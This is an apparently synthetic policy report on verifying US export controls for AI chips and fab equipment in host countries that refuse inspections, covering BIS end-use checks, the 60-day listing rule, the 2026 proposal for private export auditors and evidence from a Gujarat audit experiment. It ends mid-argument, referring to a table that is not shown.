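# Export auditors in countries that refuse inspection: checking AI chips and chip factories without the host's consent

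## What export auditors check and how a country can refuse them

Export controls are laws that limit which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and what the recipient may do with them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them, mainly targeting China. The rules still apply after delivery, so somebody has to check whether a chip sold to a particular data centre is still there a year later.

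An export auditor would be an independent firm, accredited by the exporting government, that checks whether the location, holder and use of exported goods still match their licence. The United States has no system for accrediting such firms yet. For now, US officials do the checks, and exporters do some of them. Whoever does a check needs access to a site in the host country, meaning the country where the goods are now. Refusing countries are those whose governments forbid these visits, block them in practice or control them so tightly that they prove little.

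### Why the United States controls chips and chipmaking machines

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that store, move and process data. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the audit office of the US Congress, the case for restricting advanced chips is that they are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. AI that runs on them can help with medical diagnosis and also model nuclear explosions. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but in September 2022 the National Security Advisor said the goal was now as large a lead as possible.

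Restricting chips would achieve little if China could make its own, so the October 2022 rule also covers equipment for fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. The exporting side starts from a strong position here because, according to GAO, some production steps depend on a limited number of suppliers, including firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these rules. Exporters of controlled items apply to BIS for a licence. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for China, which the applicant had to overcome with evidence. When BIS grants a licence, it can attach conditions that the holder must meet. Torres Trade Law, a law firm, describes a licence that required the holder to record the date, the customer, the customer's general location, and the item's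 model or serial number for each product demonstration in China. BIS alleged that the company had not kept those records and pursued this as a separate offence. BIS could also make admitting an auditor a licence condition, and the 2026 proposal for private auditors relies partly on this.

### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three things to verify: end-location (whether the chips are still in an authorised place), end-user (whether the organisation that acquires or accesses the computing power is legitimate) and end-use (whether that organisation is using it for a prohibited purpose). Diversion is the movement of goods to a place, user or use that the licence does not allow.

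Which of the three matters most depends on the object. A chip is easy to carry and resell. It may pass from its designer, such as Nvidia, to a company that builds servers, then to a distributor, then to one of many small resellers, and then to the customer. It can leave the country at each step, so an auditor first needs to establish where it is. For a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on wafers, the worry is what the owner makes with it. Grunewald points out in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that chipmaking equipment is large and expensive, and that smugglers rarely take it across borders. But some equipment exported legally for older, permitted types of chip has reportedly been used to produce advanced ones. An auditor who finds such a machine at its licensed address still needs to check the wafers that pass through it and the factory's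 production records.

Even for chips, a correct location does not answer the other two questions. US controls on advanced chips also apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, as the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls* explains, so a chip can be in a permitted country but held by a company the controls restrict. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance reminding exporters that sales to Chinese subsidiaries outside China need a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, plausibly infers from the wording of the guidance that such sales had been going on for over a year.

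Front companies make it even harder to establish who is using the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites the allegation that the Chinese technology firm Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through such intermediaries. Restricted buyers can also rent the hardware over the internet, which is now "a path of least resistance" according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that the export regulations did not directly cover such remote access as of July 2026, although BIS could restrict it through licence conditions.

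A chip's use is the hardest of the three to check, because the same processor can run lawful or unlawful work and looks identical either way. An auditor can compare a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, but a front company with a convincing trade would pass this check. Some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power.

An on-site inspection is best at establishing where chips are. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the company first hands over its licence, a floor plan, shipping records and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample, compare them with what the exporter reported to BIS, and take time-stamped photographs. This requires a reliable list of the chips that should be there. BIS's own records are a weak source for one because licence applications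 and export filings show how much a buyer has received over time, not what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald judge on-site inspection hard to evade even for a buyer with state backing, though nobody has tested this. They also rate it the most invasive of the ten methods they compare, which is why host governments get involved.

### End-use checks and the lists behind them

The United States already inspects exports through end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign party to a transaction. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Officials carry out a pre-license check before the goods ship to establish whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification afterwards to establish whether the goods are present and being used as intended.

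A check starts in the United States, where a specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky transactions. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host's authorities before anyone sees the goods. Afterward, the officer reports back and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance, and "unfavorable" means signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate, the site was closed to visitors or nobody could find the company.

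Checks often end without a verdict. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they failed to reach a verdict more than twice as often as they found a violation. Checks are also scarce. Grunewald reports that BIS carries out about 1,500 a year worldwide, compared with millions of controlled items.

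An unverified rating can put a company on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, BIS can list a company without evidence of wrongdoing if a check failed for reasons outside the US government's control, such as a host government's refusal to cooperate. Before a listed company can receive goods that need no licence, it must sign a statement that names their end use and destination and promises cooperation with checks on anything it took part in trading over the previous five years. BIS removes a company from the list when it completes a check or, if the host government is the obstacle, when it accepts some alternative as sufficient.

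The Entity List is more severe. It names foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence, which is often refused. The US can list a party only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party's activities go against US security or foreign policy interests, or risk doing so. Buyers with a good record can gain Validated End-User status, which lets suppliers ship them specified goods without individual licences. Data centres with that status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

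The Unverified List is a mild example of a reversed burden of proof, a rule that treats goods or buyers as non-compliant until evidence shows otherwise. Such a rule is attractive where inspectors cannot get in, because it puts buyers who provide no evidence at a disadvantage.

### Why an inspection needs the host's consent

International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga 2020), an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, traces the distinction to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which an international court considered whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision at sea. A state may make rules about conduct in other countries if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct, but it may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. Kamminga states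 categorically that enforcement without the host's consent is unlawful.

The United States can therefore apply its export rules to a chip in Shanghai and punish violations with measures taken at home, but it cannot send an officer into the data centre without China's consent. A buyer's promise to cooperate with inspections does not change this, because it binds only the company, and the company's government can still forbid the visit.

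Sending private auditors instead of officials may make the host country's consent easier to obtain, but they still need it. A commercial firm that enters with the owner's permission looks less like a foreign state at work than an embassy official does. However, the firm and its staff are subject to local law while they are in the country, and the host can prohibit the work, require a licence for it or demand to see the results first.

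States can give consent in a standing agreement or case by case, and police forces often work in one another's countries through informal contacts alone. An exporting state without consent has to bargain for access or check without visiting. It can use remote verification, which is checking from outside the host country by satellite, network signal or video, or indirect verification, which is inferring what happens at a site from trade records, supplier data, finished products or insiders' reports. Some checks fall between these methods and a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. No inspector would enter the building, but the owner would still have to comply and the host would still have to let the parcel through. The method would not work for lithography machines,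 which are too large to send in this way.

### Five obstacles to a visit

The plainest way for a country to block a check is to refuse it outright. Some host agencies do not respond when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks to conduct one, as BIS explained in a 2013 rule.

A host country can do similar damage by delaying checks or attaching conditions to them, and this strains diplomatic relations less than refusing outright. The same rule describes agencies that refuse to schedule checks promptly. A host can also agree to a visit and then choose the date, the rooms the inspector may see and the people the inspector may question. Every week of notice gives an owner more time to bring servers back or change what a production line is making.

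The host can pass laws that punish the auditor or anyone who helps. The established model is the blocking statute, which forbids people and companies to comply with another state's extraterritorial measures. Kamminga gives as examples a British act of 1980 and a European Union regulation of 1996. Both were responses to American law, so governments friendly to the United States have used blocking statutes too.

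A host may lack the capacity to help inspectors. If its customs service records servers arriving but keeps no usable record of those leaving, it could welcome every inspector and still be unable to say where the servers went. The United States often has few staff in the same places. According to Grunewald, BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Even when everyone has permitted the visit, the company whose chips, servers or factory are being checked can deceive the auditor. It can show dummy servers with copied serial-number labels in place of machines that have already gone abroad. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the people who meet them, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment runs.

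These obstacles call for different responses. Threats may persuade a government that refuses inspections, but they won't help one that lacks staff, and a dishonest auditee can still deceive inspectors when the host consents. The "unverified" rating does not distinguish between these obstacles, because it covers both buyers who cannot account for the goods and buyers whose government kept the inspectors out.

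### Where an exporting state can apply pressure

Leverage is a penalty the verifying side can impose, or a benefit it can withhold, to gain access or punish refusal. The verifying side can use it against the auditee, the auditee's suppliers or the host government.

An audited company wants to keep buying American products, and listing it directly threatens that. BIS can also impose civil penalties on foreign companies because, in the US government's phrase, "the law follows the goods". The force of a listing threat depends on how much the company needs American products, so a buyer that has stockpiled enough or already relies on smugglers has less to lose.

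Suppliers are easier to reach because many of them have assets, staff and licences within American jurisdiction. In early 2026 BIS reached settlements involving Exyte, Applied Materials and Teledyne FLIR, which Mondaq (2026) reads as evidence of aggressive policing of exports connected with China. Enforcement is weaker when chips are resold, because Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what later owners do with them unless they had knowledge that the reseller intended to divert them. BIS guidance limits this defence somewhat by requiring exporters to inquire when there are warning signs and forbidding them to deliberately avoid learning the facts.

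BIS cannot fine a host government, so it puts pressure on the country's companies. JD Supra, a legal publisher, quotes the criterion that lets BIS move a business from the Unverified List to the Entity List because of "a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government", with the timing governed by a 60-day rule. This penalizes the company for its government's decision, in the hope that it will complain to the officials responsible. Whether they listen depends on how much the government values that company's trade compared with keeping inspectors out.

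Pressure of this kind can also backfire. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it set out to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. According to Kamminga, it eventually suspended enforcement of both measures after the affected states made strong diplomatic protests and passed blocking statutes.

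## The 2026 proposal for private export auditors

In March 2026 Onni Aarne and Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed requiring companies that import controlled goods to hire export auditors, which would do much of this checking. Their case for the scheme is that the present system performs badly. They cite an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Some smugglers fear American enforcement so little that they describe their work to American reporters.

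### How the scheme would work

BIS would first choose which classes of export need an auditor. An importer of those goods would then hire a BIS-accredited firm, and BIS would approve the firm's audit plan. Applicants for accreditation could include the four largest accounting firms, testing and certification firms such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, and new companies set up for the purpose. They would compete on price while meeting BIS's standards.

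The basic method would be random on-site inspections, in which the auditor would count the servers and examine a few more closely. For chipmaking machines, the auditor would check who was using them and what for. Firms could also develop cheaper ways to detect diversion.

An auditor that found evidence of a violation would report it to BIS. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. That penalty would not cover an auditor that made every visit on schedule but overlooked evidence of a violation, so BIS would need another way to catch that.

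Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They point out that BIS has done similar work in its Validated End-User programme. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a BIS rule of November 2026 has since removed the data-centre version of that programme, which required data centres to keep inventory logs.

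Where the auditor has to go depends on the kind of violation. If a server licensed for Malaysia ends up in China, an auditor can discover that it is missing from the Malaysian data centre without entering China. China's consent matters for goods exported there legally, including licensed chips and the machines in Chinese fabs. The published summary of Aarne and Grunewald's proposal does not discuss host governments that refuse inspections, so the effects of a refusal have to be inferred from the proposal's design.

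### Two legal routes

BIS could introduce the requirement through a license exception, which would let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a license if an approved auditor monitors the goods. BIS could instead make the audit a condition of individual licenses.

The exception gives companies a reason to want an auditor, because it saves them a licence application. But it works badly for countries that refuse inspection, because BIS would not review each sale beforehand and might learn that the host was blocking visits only after the chips had arrived. BIS could limit the exception to countries where auditors had already worked freely, or hold back later shipments until an auditor had inspected the first.

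A licence condition lets BIS consider the destination before anything ships. If the host then blocks the audit, BIS has to decide whether to punish a buyer for its government's refusal.

The November 2026 rule gives BIS more licences to which it could attach audits. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve the problem before proceeding. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described draft proposals from earlier in the year that included possible on-site inspections by US authorities for medium-sized chip purchases,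 but Fudan University reports that BIS withdrew the draft before formally issuing it.

The same rule makes the auditor's job harder because it covers computing power that customers rent remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Finding every server in its rack would not tell an auditor whether a restricted company was using them from abroad.

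To check for this, the auditor would need the data centre's billing records and usage logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest calculating each customer's total computing work by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the time it was active and the number of chips. The cloud company would do the calculation and compare the result with the hours it had billed. A customer could still stay under a limit by dividing its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

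### What 70 inspections a month could find

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price. At 840 visits a year, that is roughly $3,000 a visit. They treat the cost as an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. Even as an upper bound, $3,000 is not much to cover a foreign inspection team's flights, time and report. Auditors could stay within that figure more easily by using local staff, but those are the people a host government can most easily threaten.

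If the chance of detection, *p*, is the same each month and the months are independent, a diverted chip escapes detection for six months with probability (1 − *p*)⁶. For a 95% chance of detection within six months, this must equal 0.05, so auditors would have about a 39% chance of finding the diversion in any one month.

This estimate depends on chips being concentrated in large data centres. If 70 visits cover 39% of a million chips, the average visit covers about 5,600. If the chips were spread evenly over sites of 500 each, 70 visits a month would cover only 3.5% of them, and the chance of detection within six months would fall to about 19%.

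It also assumes that auditors can get in. The table below shows what happens if some visits fail at random, for instance because a visa arrives late or a site is shut that day.

| Planned visits that succeed | Chance of detection in one month | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 95% |
| Half | 20% | 73% |
| A quarter | 10% | 46% |

The auditor can make up for this kind of loss by paying for more visits. If half the visits fail, it can plan 140 a month instead of 70. That would cost about $5 million a year, or only 0.01% of the chips' purchase price, even if a failed visit cost as much as a successful one.

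If the host chooses which sites to close, the chance of detection is zero for any chip that the records place at a closed site, however many inspections the auditor carries out elsewhere. The average chance of detection can therefore be misleading. It would still be about 86% if the host closed sites holding a tenth of the chips and left the rest open, but a company planning to divert chips would record them at the closed sites if it could.

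BIS could respond by reversing the burden of proof and counting chips at a closed site as diverted. Closing a site would then no longer protect a smuggler. But the rule would equally penalize honest companies whose government kept the auditors out.

The 95% figure also holds only if an auditor who reaches the right site notices the missing chip. A simple count would reveal an empty rack but miss a dummy server. If the company has replaced 10% of its servers with dummies and the auditor opens 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is about 88%. If the company has replaced only 1%, the chance falls to about 18%. To catch small thefts, auditors therefore need a test that they can run quickly on many machines.

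### The auditor's incentives and the Gujarat experiment

Under this scheme the importer would hire the auditor and presumably pay it. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient firm, and an auditor that reported violations could lose customers.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who took readings three times a year. To keep audits accurate, the rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average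 for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
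- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

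Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

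Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement probably did not come from attracting better auditors. The new system still did not end false reporting. For particles, 39% of audit readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise that comparison. They expected the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor who earned a good fixed fee. The researchers also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

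In the export auditor scheme, as summarised, the audited company picks its own auditor, which was also the central weakness of Gujarat's old system. BIS could fix this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on importers. It could also repeat a fifth of the inspections, or about 168 visits a year for each million chips. That would add substantially to the 1,500 or so checks BIS now makes worldwide, so other accredited firms might have to do some of the repeat visits.

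The seller could also employ the inspectors. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that auditors employed by a global clothing brand produced higher-quality audits of its suppliers and recorded more violations. A chipmaker's staff would likewise know the product well. But the clothing brand was checking its suppliers, whereas a chipmaker would be checking its customers and could lose sales if it found a violation.

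Even an independent auditor needs evidence that the audited company did not write itself. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates, in which buyers state what they will do with the goods, because a buyer planning to divert them will not admit it on the form.

### When the host government controls the auditor

In Gujarat, the regulator helped run the experiment and could have a polluting plant's electricity cut off. The government of a refusing country may prefer that auditors find nothing, and changes that protect auditors from their clients do much less to protect them from the state. The government can withdraw an audit firm's business licence or prosecute the firm's staff, and Chinese law already limits private investigation.

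Random assignment works only if the pool contains independent firms. If the host decides which firms may operate, BIS would be choosing at random from firms the host had already approved. BIS could accredit firms with no other business in the country and rotate their inspectors in from abroad. These firms would have less to lose by displeasing the host, but their visits would cost more and the inspectors would still need visas from the host.

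Central payment is the easiest change to keep, because BIS could run the fund from the United States. It would stop the importer from using the fee to buy a favourable report, but it would not compensate auditors for the risk of prison. Gujarat's most accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate, and a bonus of that size is unlikely to persuade someone to defy the police.

Staging undermines repeat inspections the most, because a government that can stage the first visit can also stage the second. If both teams see the same prepared room, their reports will agree, and a system that pays for accuracy will reward both teams. BIS needs a comparison that is harder for the host to stage. It could use delay-based location checks, which estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a network signal, or have randomly chosen chips sent to an embassy. Either method would test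 whether the auditor had reported the chips' location correctly, but wouldn't show what the owner was using them for.

The penalty for failing to carry out an audit plan could also give auditors a reason to accept a restricted tour and call it an inspection, if BIS applies it when the host turns them away. BIS should pay the same fee for a documented refusal as for a completed visit, and reserve penalties for auditors that conceal obstruction.

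### Video inspection as a fallback

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways an auditor who cannot enter the country might inspect a site by video. Fixed cameras can show the same equipment over a long period, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. They rate both methods as moderately effective, a step below on-site inspection, though again without testing them.

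During a video walkthrough, the employee shows the outside of the building, the server rooms and the serial numbers. The auditor picks racks without warning, asks the employee to open them and compares the contents with the inventory. To show that the video is live, the employee might have to hold up a code that the auditor has just sent. The camera also adds a signed time and location to the recording.

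Fixed cameras need more preparation. Each should hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies the device, and another camera should keep it in view to record any tampering. Nuclear inspectors have used fixed cameras for years, but their purpose-built models are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found one ordinary security camera that seemed suitable but could not confirm that it recorded the time and location in its video data. Laser scanners could add a separate check by detecting movement around the equipment.

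These precautions make deception harder but not impossible. AI can now generate false video in real time, so the auditor should control the encrypted connection and make unpredictable requests. A certificate can show which camera sent the pictures, but the camera may be pointing at dummy servers. To check a suspicious machine over video, the auditor has to rely on an employee to test it, or ask for the chip to be switched on so that it can prove its identity cryptographically.

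Video can help more when inspectors are scarce than when the host is hostile. If each video check had an independent 50% chance of exposing a diversion that a visit would have caught, the chance of detection within six months would be 73% at the original rate of 70 checks a month, and more checks would raise it. But a company that has learned to fool the system may fool it every time, and then repeating the check would not help.

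Video also requires the host's cooperation. Somebody has to install the fixed cameras, and the government can forbid the company to send the footage abroad. A video walkthrough keeps the auditor out of reach of the local police, who can still reach the employee holding the camera. BIS should therefore not treat video as equivalent to a visit the host has refused. It could accept video for a limited time, with smaller shipments, and require a visit before allowing larger ones.

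## American end-use checks in China

American officials already inspect some exported goods in China, and their record suggests what private auditors could expect there. China blocked these inspections for a time, then allowed them again under pressure. BIS failed to carry out some inspections it had ordered, so not every missed inspection was due to a Chinese refusal.

### Visits on the ministry's terms

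An officer needs approval from China's Ministry of Commerce to check American goods in mainland China. The two governments set the terms in an agreement called the end-use visit understanding. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023) summarises a congressional committee's complaints that the ministry has to approve the checks and that officers have only 180 days after shipment to make them. In other countries, officers have up to five years and a good deal of discretion.

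A favorable rating from a check in China covers only the beginning of the goods' working life, because servers and chipmaking machines stay useful for years and officers have only 180 days to check them, about a tenth of the time they have elsewhere. A buyer that planned to divert servers could leave them in place for six months, pass the check and then move them. A fab could make permitted chips until the inspection period ended and then switch to advanced ones.

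The same limit would badly weaken Aarne and Grunewald's private audit scheme if China applied it to private firms, because the scheme relies on visits that continue month after month. If auditors could not return after 180 days, the 95% chance of detection would hold only for chips that disappeared almost as soon as they arrived.

The committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the terms or restrict exports to China further. Even within the 180 days, American officers could not count on the ministry's help. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a briefing on the October 2022 rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called getting the ministry to take part in a check "challenging to say the least".

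### The 60-day rule

On 7 October 2022, the day it tightened the controls on chips, BIS also set a deadline for end-use checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the policy came in two documents. A rule made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for putting a company on the Entity List, and a memorandum set the timetable:

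1. BIS asks for a check. If nobody has completed it after 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass and the host government is still preventing the check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.
3. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whether to list it.

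The deadlines start a review, so listing is not automatic. But a company that had never been listed could be on the Entity List a little over four months after BIS first asked to visit.

For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began at once and ended on 6 December. BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the list on the day of the announcement, but did not say which it had listed because of their government and which for other reasons. So, as Akin Gump points out, it was unclear which companies faced the second deadline.

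The new timetable is also hard to fit within the 180-day limit. If BIS asks for a visit more than 120 days after shipment, the limit passes before the first 60-day stage ends, and the ministry could then answer that the request had expired. BIS has to ask within 60 days of shipment to complete both stages while a visit is still possible.

### What changed after October 2022

According to Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, the threat worked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* reports his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in January 2024. He said China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS completed over 130 there in the year after it.

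The end of China's pandemic restrictions is another possible explanation. The restrictions had made travel and visits difficult during much of the same period, and China lifted most of them in December 2022 and January 2023. But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported in early December that Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, had already seen a "change in attitude" at the ministry. The deadline therefore likely had its own effect, though the end of the restrictions probably made the later visits easier.

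Kurland's claim about the two years before the policy may be slightly too strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) removed nine Chinese companies from the Unverified List in the October rule because it had verified them. According to Akin Gump, BIS had added seven of the nine only that February. Either some visits took place in the months before the rule, or BIS accepted other evidence from these companies.

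Yangtze Memory Technologies was among the 31 companies that BIS put on the Unverified List on 7 October. JD Supra describes it as a state-owned company and China's largest maker of NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. BIS moved the company to the Entity List through *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), which took effect on 16 December, ten days after the second deadline.

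The dates match the new timetable, but the stated reason for the listing was the risk that Yangtze Memory would pass American technology to companies already on the Entity List, such as Huawei. The case therefore does not show that a blocked visit alone is enough to get a company listed. The listing also removed most of BIS's leverage over Yangtze Memory, which now had less American trade to protect by admitting inspectors.

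### Comparing the claim with the audit

In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an audit of BIS's post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. It gives the number that BIS selected in each fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

| Fiscal year | Verifications selected | Exports to China and Hong Kong | One verification per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 18,600 exports |
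| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 10,300 exports |

Kurland says China allowed no verifications in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, while the table shows that BIS selected 146. Both can be correct if nearly all of the 146 were in Hong Kong or were blocked, but the audit does not give the number in either group. The table includes Hong Kong, where BIS has a separate officer, and it counts verifications that BIS approved, whether or not anyone completed them. If the ministry blocked a visit, the case could still appear in the table, and a specialist could have closed it as "unverified".

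The figures for the following year are also hard to compare. Fiscal year 2023 began six days before the new policy, so it covers almost the same period as Kurland's 130 checks. But his figure counts end-use checks in general and may include pre-license checks, which the table leaves out. If all 130 were post-shipment visits to the mainland, about 108 of the 238 verifications were either in Hong Kong or never completed. If some of the 130 were pre-license checks, that number would be higher.

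Both sources show a sharp change. BIS selected about three times as many verifications in fiscal year 2023 as in an average earlier year. The number fell by 27% the next year but stayed more than twice as high as before the policy. Some of this increase probably reflects BIS's own choices, because asking for a visit became more worthwhile once a refusal had consequences. The evidence that China let more inspectors in comes mainly from BIS officials, who had an interest in showing that their policy worked.

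The last column of the table makes coverage look worse than it was because many exports are harmless goods that BIS has no reason to inspect. BIS rightly made this objection to a similar comparison in the audit of its Russian enforcement. The share of controlled goods that inspectors check would be a better measure, but neither audit gives it.

### What went wrong inside BIS

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications in the table open for months or years. In 23 of these cases, nobody had conducted the verification. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million in total. At BIS's request, the auditors removed descriptions of the goods from the public version of the audit.

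Officers had carried out most of the other 76 checks, but specialists in the United States had not finished rating the results and sending them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable result and five after an unfavorable or unverified one. Half of the 76 stayed open for more than a year, and eight for two years or longer.

In 13 cases with bad results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that BIS uses to screen licence applicants. In five, they had not opened the preliminary investigation that the guidance required. A company could therefore fail an inspection and apply for its next licence without attracting extra attention.

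The auditors blamed poor supervision and did not mention Chinese obstruction. BIS's case system cannot send reminders, and BIS managers learned of the problem only from the audit. The auditors recommended ensuring that specialists tell officers to conduct the verifications, which suggests that some requests never reached an officer. The public text does not give the history of each case, so China may still have blocked some of the 23.

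BIS's delays can also run past the 180-day limit in China's terms. BIS had approved all these verifications by September 2024, so for any goods on the mainland the limit had expired long before the auditors finished their work in February 2026. China would not have needed to refuse a check on those goods.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and blamed weaknesses inherited from the previous administration. But similar problems go back much further. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* found in 2006 that BIS had done none of the post-shipment verifications required by five licences for China. Another 11 licences had required technical reports, but nobody reviewed them to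 check whether the companies were complying. BIS would need to fix this before it relied on private auditors, because it would have to review their reports too.

Staffing explains part of the record. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) counted 11 export control officers in nine locations, including mainland China and Hong Kong. It also cites a former BIS official who recalled only one employee proficient in Mandarin. More officers could make the visits that current staff have no time for, but they would still need the ministry's approval.

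Even a company's presence on the Unverified List does not show who was at fault. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 18 additions in its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025), including five in China and six in Finland. BIS could distinguish the causes by recording when it asked for each visit, when the host government answered and when the officer arrived. It should also record whether the company or the government turned the officer away.

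### What a refusal says about the company

BIS has justified listing companies over blocked visits by arguing that when a government deliberately prevents a check over a sustained period, this may create a significant risk that the company is or will be involved in activities against American interests (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). The strength of this argument depends on who decided to refuse the visit.

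Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies are diverting goods. If companies decide for themselves, perhaps 90% of the diverters and 30% of the honest ones would refuse an inspection. An honest company might refuse to protect trade secrets, for example. Nine diverters and 27 honest companies would then refuse, and the chance that a refusing company is a diverter would be

9 / (9 + 27) = 25%.

Refusing a visit raises the probability of diversion from 10% to 25%, but three-quarters of the companies that refused are still honest. Only one diverter and 63 honest companies would agree to a visit, so the probability of diversion among them would fall to about 1.6% before any inspection.

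If the government makes every company refuse, the ten diverters and the 90 honest companies all refuse. The chance that a refusing company is a diverter stays at 10%, so BIS learns nothing from the refusals. The table shows how this chance differs between these cases and when a government protects particular companies. The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

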